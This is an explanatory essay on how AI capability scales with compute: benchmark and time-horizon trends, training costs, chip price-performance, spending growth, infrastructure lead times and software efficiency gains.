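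Among the models Denain compared, those trained with more compute were often newer and had better training methods, so those methods probably account for part of the 12 points. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, beat older models trained with the same compute. The trend left out many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

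Scores on both benchmarks now have little room to rise. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because the test is saturated, and the top score on its page is 95.45%. Starting from 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP and gaining 12 points per tenfold increase, compute alone would bring a training run as large as Grok 4's to only about 57%. Better algorithms and data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must account for most of the remaining gap.

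A larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), estimates what the best models at each level of compute can achieve. Zhang and colleagues collected about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and evaluated roughly 2,000 more models themselves. Most had gone through further training after pretraining, such as practice in following instructions. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve in log pretraining compute that about 98% of models should fall below. They used the 98% line rather than the highest score because the data contained many outliers. The table gives the curve's value at 10²⁴ FLOP.

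| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To see how long such estimates last, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many newer models were above the curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval. The test periods were only three months long, which weakens the evidence that the curves are stable. However, when Zhang and colleagues evaluated models released as late as March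 2026, the old curves still held for most tasks, with mathematics again the main exception.

The attainable MATH Level 5 score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, so larger models kept a clear advantage there. Both comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed, but not the training compute. Some of the newer small models had probably trained on far more text, which would explain how the MMLU-Pro score could more than triple while the score attainable with a given amount of compute barely changed.

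Further training also made the effect of compute easier to see. Among models that had only been pretrained, those trained with more compute quite often scored lower than those trained with less. After further training, the best scores rose much more consistently with compute. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw score. A developer with a good recipe for further training can therefore expect gains from compute that a developer with a poor one may not get.

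Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by checking whether models released after the exam did better on it than their scores on an older test predicted. Across 90 models, the excess was positive but not statistically significant, which doesn't rule out a modest effect.

### Human standard deviations

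Percentages depend on how hard the questions are, so another way to measure models is to compare them with people. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute moves a model up by about one standard deviation, or perhaps 1.2, within a human profession. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A model one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of people in the profession, and a model two above is better than 98%. In its central scenario, Redwood Research also assumes that the same tenfold increase allows three times as many copies of the model to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

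The main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on admissions exams with known distributions of human scores. GPT-4 scored higher by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, 0.5 on the SAT, and 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 used 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which implies an average gain of about two-thirds to one standard deviation per tenfold increase. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were also about one standard deviation apart on programming and mathematics competitions, and OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1.

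Other comparisons give much higher figures. Data from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, suggest 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the correlation between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6. Redwood Research calls the estimate speculative, with "huge error bars". The estimate rests on a few models and mixes exams taken by the public with skill inside a profession, so it is useful mainly as a sense of scale.

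Even here, the apparent size of a step depends on the unit. In a profession of two million people, moving up one standard deviation from the median takes someone from about 1,000,000th place to 300,000th. The next three steps lead to 50,000th, 2,700th and 63rd place. Each step is one standard deviation, but the improvement in rank grows from about threefold to more than fortyfold. Redwood Research considered a rival rule in which each tenfold increase improves a model's rank by a factor of 20. It thought this rule might be better near the top of the human range but was too slow beyond it.

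### Are logarithmic returns poor returns?

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord argues that the smooth lines on scaling charts are evidence of very poor returns. If each equal gain in quality multiplies the resources needed, those resources grow exponentially. Computer scientists usually take such growth as a sign that a problem is intractable, or that the method amounts to brute force, like trying every possible solution. The growth stays exponential if better algorithms only divide the compute needed by a constant.

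Ord makes a similar argument about loss. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is slower than exponential growth, but algorithms are rarely considered practical if the compute they need grows faster than the third power of the problem's size.

The 20th power depends on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach. If accuracy is instead defined as 1 divided by the reducible loss, the corrected 2022 law gives a power of about 5.6, which is still steep.

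Ord thinks scaling could still have made sense for developers. Early models were so cheap that a company could afford to spend thousands of times more, and a system able to do much of the world's work would be enormously valuable. Financial returns may also grow faster than technical measures of quality. He describes scaling as poor but predictable, and adds that the human mind, which learns from far less text, shows that much more efficient methods are possible.

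His distinction between technical quality and value is where critics of the pessimistic view have concentrated. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains on short questions can add up to large gains on long tasks. Suppose a task has t steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is p^t. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for the number of steps gives

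H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)). With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

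Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long. This matters commercially because employers pay for much human work by the hour.

When mistakes are rare, the task length H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. The argument therefore depends on each tenfold increase in compute continuing to reduce the error rate by a constant factor. If that increase halves the error rate, it doubles the task length, and the returns follow a power law. If the error rate stops falling, perhaps because the task contains ambiguities that no model can resolve, task length stops growing.

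The compounding is also easy to overstate. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, a short forum version of the argument, described the success rate as improving exponentially, but a commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that for a task of fixed length, p^t is only a polynomial in p. The longest task the model can complete at a fixed success rate does grow faster than linearly.

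Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words with a number attached to each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. However, the experiment had at most four sizes per model family, too few to establish a scaling law.

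Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that it stays constant. Within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best performer, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall so low. Accuracy fell partly because the text was getting longer and partly because it contained the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models made more errors later. This affected larger models just as much, but it did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

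In real work, mistakes don't always ruin the result. A programmer who breaks something can run the tests and fix it, and so can a model, which makes long tasks easier than p^t implies. The formula shows why returns can be much better on long tasks than on short questions, but the rate at which task length grows with compute has to be measured on long tasks.

### Sudden jumps on single tasks

The same formula helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model with 90% accuracy per step succeeds 0.5% of the time, which looks like inability. The success rate rises to 8% at 95% accuracy per step, 61% at 99%, and 95% at 99.9%. Gradual gains in accuracy per step can therefore look like a sudden jump on a chart of task success.

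Some researchers therefore argue that many reported jumps, often called emergent abilities, are artefacts of the metric. If giving the same answers partial credit turns a jump into a gentle slope, the scoring rule produced the jump. Another check is to run the model thousands of times on each problem, which makes a rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% visible before the score climbs sharply. Question formats can also create jumps. The models that scored below chance on GPQA Diamond would have improved just by learning the format.

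A jump that is an artefact of scoring can still matter. A program that is 95% correct is of little use to a customer who needs it to work, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right measure there. Some jumps may also be real changes in the model. In the theory that links scaling laws to the frequency of skills, a model learns each skill at a particular point, and the total loss is smooth only because there are so many skills. Average performance over many tasks could then rise steadily with compute even if performance on a single task did not. Predicting the average is safer than predicting when a particular ability will arrive.

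### Choosing the vertical axis

Task length can also serve as a scale for capability in general. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues compared time horizons with capabilities on their own scale and found

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was fairly close, with capability accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Replacing C with k ln F + b turns the formula into

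time horizon = constant × F^(3.69k)

At the average k of 0.168, the exponent is 0.62, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about four. Using each Llama family's own k gives multiples from just under three to more than five. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared compute and time horizons directly and found a factor of about five, though comparisons within model families are a better test.

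For the same models, capability points therefore rise with the logarithm of compute, while time horizon rises as a power of compute. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year. That growth is linear, but the formula converts it into a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold a year. The odds of a correct answer on an ordinary benchmark also follow a power law in compute. The ECI formula gives these odds as e^(α(C − D)), so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies them by a fixed factor.

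Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal spacing comes from the logistic formula, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. ECI scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. If most of the new, difficult ones test coding, a model that is especially good at coding will appear to have made a larger general advance than it has.

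Time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but treating it as an amount of ability has strange consequences. If the horizon more than doubled from one model to the next, the latest model would represent more progress than all earlier AI research combined. The length of a task also depends on who does it. An expert may need ten minutes for something that takes a beginner a day, yet few people would call the expert a hundred times as intelligent.

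Revenue is more relevant to a company deciding how much to spend, but it depends on competition, prices and how quickly customers adapt, as well as on the model. No neutral scale exists for judging whether the returns to compute are good or bad, so anyone making a claim about them has to specify the measure. An investor, a customer and a safety researcher may reasonably choose different measures.

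The timing of progress depends less on the choice of scale. If a cut in compute delays a model by seven months, the delay is seven months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

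## From dollars to compute

Loss and benchmark curves show how many FLOP a better model needs, but developers pay for compute in dollars. How many FLOP a dollar buys depends on what chips cost, how long they last and how much of that time they spend on useful arithmetic.

### The cost of a training run

Developers train most large models on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once, and often rent them by the hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run as

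cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips often have to wait for data. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the useful FLOP from one chip in one hour.

Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 25% utilisation it does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP an hour. If the run used only H100s at that rate, it would take about 560 million chip-hours, or four months on 200,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.1 billion, and each dollar would buy about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

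Both inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu use prices from $1.50 to $3.00 and pretraining utilisation from 15% to 35%, which would put the cost of Grok 4 between $600 million and $2.8 billion. They chose that utilisation range for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, so the true cost may be nearer the low end.

Reinforcement learning raises the cost of a given amount of training compute, because generating text uses the chips less fully. Denain and Wu put utilisation there at 5% to 20%. If half of Grok 4's training FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, training it would cost about $2 billion instead of $1.1 billion.

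Some leading models cost much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, that is at most about $225 million per model. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only most of them.

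### What a chip-hour pays for

Equipment makes up most of the price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it.

To compare the two kinds of cost, Epoch AI turns the up-front sum into a yearly charge that covers wear and the return investors expect. Each dollar spent on servers and networking becomes 24 cents a year, and each dollar on buildings becomes 13 cents, because buildings last longer. The whole data centre then costs about $8.5 billion a year.

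The lifetime of the equipment is one of the biggest factors in that figure. The data centre costs about $13 billion a year if servers last three years, and $7 billion if they last seven. A chip can still work after three years but make poor use of electricity and floor space compared with a newer one, so its useful life depends partly on how fast hardware improves.

Electricity is a small item by comparison. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads that add 14% to that draw. That comes to roughly $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. Securing power can delay a data centre by years, but doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of compute by only about 7%.

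The result is similar for a single chip. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. At 24 cents a year per dollar of purchase price, that comes to $6,240 a year, or 71 cents for every hour of the year. The rest of a $2 hourly rental price has to cover networking, the building, electricity, idle hours and the owner's profit.

Rental prices also depend on demand. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year and suggests that buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. A developer renting chips could therefore get less compute per dollar in 2026 than in 2025, although new chips were better value than old ones.

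### Experiments, final runs and customers

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models it never released.

Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

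| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. The table also compares dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs' share of computation is probably higher than their share of spending.

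Running models for customers takes another large part of the budget. According to Epoch AI figures drawn from press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. If a tenth of that R&D compute went into final runs, as at OpenAI, those runs took about 6% of Anthropic's total compute spending.

Given these shares, the price of a final run greatly understates the cost of reaching a new level of capability, because a developer first has to find out what works. Training runs can also grow faster than budgets for a while, since a developer could double the size of its final runs without buying more chips by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

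Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, unlike earlier generations, used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

### How fast the bill has grown

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach et al.) estimates that spending on the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. It divides a fivefold yearly growth in training compute from 2010 to 2022 by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware.

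More recent growth looks much the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs have grown 3.5-fold. At those rates, compute rises tenfold in about 17 months and cost in about 22. However, leading companies now publish little about their models, and Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models since early 2025. GPT-5 and the Claude models show that a developer can advance without setting a new compute record each time.

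The difference between the two growth rates comes mainly from better chips. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold over that longer period, also about 49% a year.

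Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by nearly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% figure is based on peak speeds, so a developer who can't keep the new chips as busy as the old ones gains less. Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap in these data because Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturers rather than what an outside customer would pay.

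### The price of the next tenfold step

The table shows the price of increasing compute tenfold over two or four years, both on unchanged hardware and on hardware that improves by 49% a year.

| Cost of the latest run | Ten times the compute, same hardware | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | $45 million | $20 million |
| $100 million | $1 billion | $450 million | $200 million |
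| $1 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $45 billion | $20 billion |

Two years of hardware improvement at 49% a year cut the price of a step by a little more than half. If the rate were 36% or 66%, the third row's $4.5 billion would become $5.4 billion or $3.6 billion. After almost six years at 49%, ten times the compute would cost no more than the original run. Frontier developers don't wait that long. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a $1 billion run is followed 17 months later by one that uses ten times the compute and costs about $5.7 billion.

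These prices cover only the final run. If final runs stay at a tenth of R&D compute, a lab that spends $4.5 billion on a final run would spend $45 billion on R&D compute in total. That is close to the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Two years later, after another tenfold step in training compute, the run would cost $20 billion and total R&D compute would cost $200 billion.

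Company budgets have so far kept up with that kind of growth. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI expected the worldwide total for AI to approach $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

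Leading developers can still grow their compute faster than the industry as a whole, because most AI chips belong to or serve someone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could quadruple each year only if the world's did too, which would require capital spending on AI to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

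Borrowing may delay the limit. The largest developers' plans already cost far more than their profits, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop them. Compute would keep growing for some years even if spending stayed flat, because each year's purchases add to chips that still work and newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

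### Why larger steps take longer

A developer with a few million dollars can start training almost at once, but one with $100 billion has to wait for others to build what it needs. Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to go from planning a project to deploying the resulting model for different sizes of investment.

| Investment in compute | What has to happen | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
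| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or thousands of chips at short notice, enough for a training run of around 10²⁴ FLOP, the scale of DeepSeek-V3. For the largest runs, chip production is the limit, however much a developer can spend. One analysis estimates that each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times, though a later passage implies eight months, or possibly only four.

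Epoch AI argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They prefer to fund a tenfold step, see whether the resulting products make money, and then decide on the next. As lead times lengthen, more time passes between these decisions. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, as it had up to mid-2025, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

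The slowdown depends on investors waiting for results. If a company orders its second data centre while the first is still under construction, the second can open soon after the first. So far, developers have tended to order ahead like this. Since the analysis, growth in OpenAI's compute spending has risen from 2.2-fold a year to about threefold, supported by contracts for data centres that had not yet been built. Some builders have also finished faster than usual. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a data centre of that size normally takes one to two years. But that was a single data centre, and a chip factory is much harder to build quickly.

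The lead times apply to a developer's total compute rather than to one training run. Epoch AI pointed out that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work. After that, a developer that wants a larger run has to add capacity, which takes time as well as money.

### Repeating an old step

The table of tenfold steps shows what it costs to reach a level of capability for the first time. Reaching that level after someone else has done so costs far less, and the cost keeps falling.

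The best evidence on this comes from the price of running models. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

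How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how long ago a score first became possible. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score first becomes possible, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then erode.

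An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Better chips can explain only a small part of any of these estimates, since a 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips accounts for about 16% of a 13-fold yearly fall on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest must come from more efficient software and from companies accepting lower profits on each answer.

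The 13-fold figure doesn't measure the cost of training. A cheap model may exist only because its developer first trained an expensive one, and the price per question doesn't show how much of that investment the developer recovers. The figure also doesn't measure what customers pay on average, because many choose the newest model over the cheapest adequate one. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article also pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so some of the fall in price may be a subsidy from investors.

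The fall is much smaller across the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined about 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores to track the price of a model of constant quality, which roughly halved each year from 2025 to 2026. The price of the same named model fell by only about 10% a year, and the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated yearly fall in the constant-quality price by two-thirds.

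Zhu and Roodman measure different things. A business that needs the same GPQA-level answers as last year can get them for a small fraction of the old price, but one that always gives its hardest work to the latest reasoning model may save nothing.

Imitation can also make training cheaper. A follower can read published papers, train on a leading model's answers, or learn that a goal is achievable, and so skip many of the experiments that take up most of the leader's R&D compute. Followers that do this should spend a larger share of their own R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax may fit this pattern, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

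### A developer on a fixed budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* asks what happens to a developer whose budget never grows. Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the other increases its spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so even the fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. Loss follows a version of the 2022 law:

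L = 1.7 + 1,070 C^−0.155

The gap in loss widens and then narrows. It peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the richer developer is spending $70,000 on a model. After ten years, both models are close to the floor of 1.7 and the gap is only 0.09, although the richer developer now spends about $340 million, roughly 340,000 times as much as its rival. With the much lower exponent of the 2020 law, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak.

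Gundlach and colleagues infer that rules aimed only at the largest training runs may not keep powerful capabilities from becoming widely accessible. But whether the two developers converge depends heavily on how one measures the lead. Measured in years, the lead grows without end. The developer with the fixed budget needs 9.7 years to match what its rival had after five, and 19.3 years to match what it had after ten. If capability rises by 8 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, as in the Llama models, the difference in spending after ten years produces a gap of 44 to 83 points, which also keeps growing.

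They try to answer this objection by converting loss into MMLU scores, and again find that the two developers converge. But MMLU has a maximum score, so any two improving models must converge on it eventually. When they require several correct answers in a row, the richer developer keeps its advantage for longer. They also accept that small differences in loss may matter a great deal in competition between AI systems, and that reinforcement learning may teach models skills they could not learn from predicting any amount of human text.

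Assuming that both developers get the same algorithms at the same time favors the poorer one, because much of the knowledge behind frontier models is now secret and a developer with $1,000 can't run the experiments to rediscover it. The richer developer's spending is also limited, since after 20 years of 3.57-fold annual growth, a single training run would cost more than $100 trillion, about the yearly output of the world economy.

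Convergence is more plausible for people who run models than for those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model that a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, which would soon let users run the largest models available. Among commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best have drawn closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI has found that open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. However, large companies train most of these models, so cheap access to an old level of capability still depends on someone having first paid the high cost of reaching it.

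## How software progress lowers the price of a step

Better chips make each FLOP cheaper, and better training methods reduce the number of FLOP a developer needs. These improvements in method are called software progress, and they include new network designs, cleaner training text and settings that waste less compute.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine growth in compute and growth in efficiency in one measure:

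effective compute = G × C

C is training compute, and G is the efficiency gained from software since a reference date. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a third of the compute, G is 3 relative to last year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀ G + log₁₀ C

Suppose a developer uses five times as much compute as it did a year ago and trains three times as efficiently. Its effective compute is then 15 times as high, an increase of 1.18 orders of magnitude, with 0.70 from compute and 0.48 from software. At that pace, effective compute rises tenfold every ten months. With growth in compute alone, the same increase would take 17 months.

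The price of a step falls as a result. For a developer whose last run cost $1 billion, ten times the effective compute would cost $10 billion today. A year later, the threefold gain in efficiency and a 49% improvement in chips would cut that to about $2.2 billion. After two years it would be about $500 million, half the cost of the original run. These figures leave out the cost of the experiments that produce the better methods.

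In the 2022 scaling law, effective compute simply takes the place of C:

L = E + K(GC)^−κ

Software progress of this kind shifts the curve sideways without making it steeper. Halving the reducible loss still takes about 50 times the effective compute, but the developer has to buy only part of that increase.

### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute a new method needs. They can estimate it from the historical record or by training models with old and new methods.

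The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho and other researchers, who compared hundreds of language models in 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises their result as an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency rose by a little over four orders of magnitude, while training compute grew by about seven.

Newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the total gain over 11 years to about a tenth, which would lower the yearly rate only from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a still lower rate for image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

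In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model's loss on any fixed text depends partly on how closely its training data resembles that text.

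Better data raised efficiency 12-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Grok 4's training run used 50 million times as much compute, and leading developers also have unpublished methods, so this result is a poor guide to the rate of progress at the frontier.

### Advancing the frontier and catching up

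Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate scale from technique using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. Any technique that adds 0.79 therefore has the same effect as ten times the compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model.

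Between the first and last periods in the data, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. That is a gain of about 3.5 times a year, measured from the midpoint of the first period to the midpoint of the last.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That estimate is probably too high, and software's share too low. The best model in the first period of their data is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI released GPT-4 during the same months. From that weaker starting point, the compute of the top models rose almost 5,000-fold by the release of GPT-4.5, about 19 months later. If it had grown fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, it would have risen only about 13-fold. At that rate, and with efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, software would account for about 44% of the growth in effective compute.

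The rates are much higher for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model that scored at least 15% on the adjusted MMLU-Pro scale, a level first passed in January 2023. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With small developers included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold.

| Estimate | Total gain | Approximate gain per year |
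|---|---|---|
| Historical language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Small-scale experiments, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Progress shared by all developers (Mertens and colleagues) | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Reaching an old score, major developers (Mertens and colleagues) | 50-fold | 6-fold |
| Reaching an old score, all developers (Mertens and colleagues) | 8,000-fold | 60-fold |

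The last two yearly rates spread the gain over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025.

Part of the difference arises because tracking the smallest successful model means picking the most efficient of hundreds, and efficiency varies widely. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Compared with small developers' models, DeepSeek's were on average 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft's 60 times. The 50-fold fall among major developers is therefore the 7.5-fold shared gain multiplied by about seven for the best company's methods and the best individual model.

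Followers that train on a stronger model's answers also seem more efficient than they are, because a 6NT estimate leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. A follower can repeat a small run many times until the recipe works, and it can aim at a known test. On MATH Level 5, the gap in efficiency between a company's better and worse models was 186-fold rather than 41-fold, which may mean that some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

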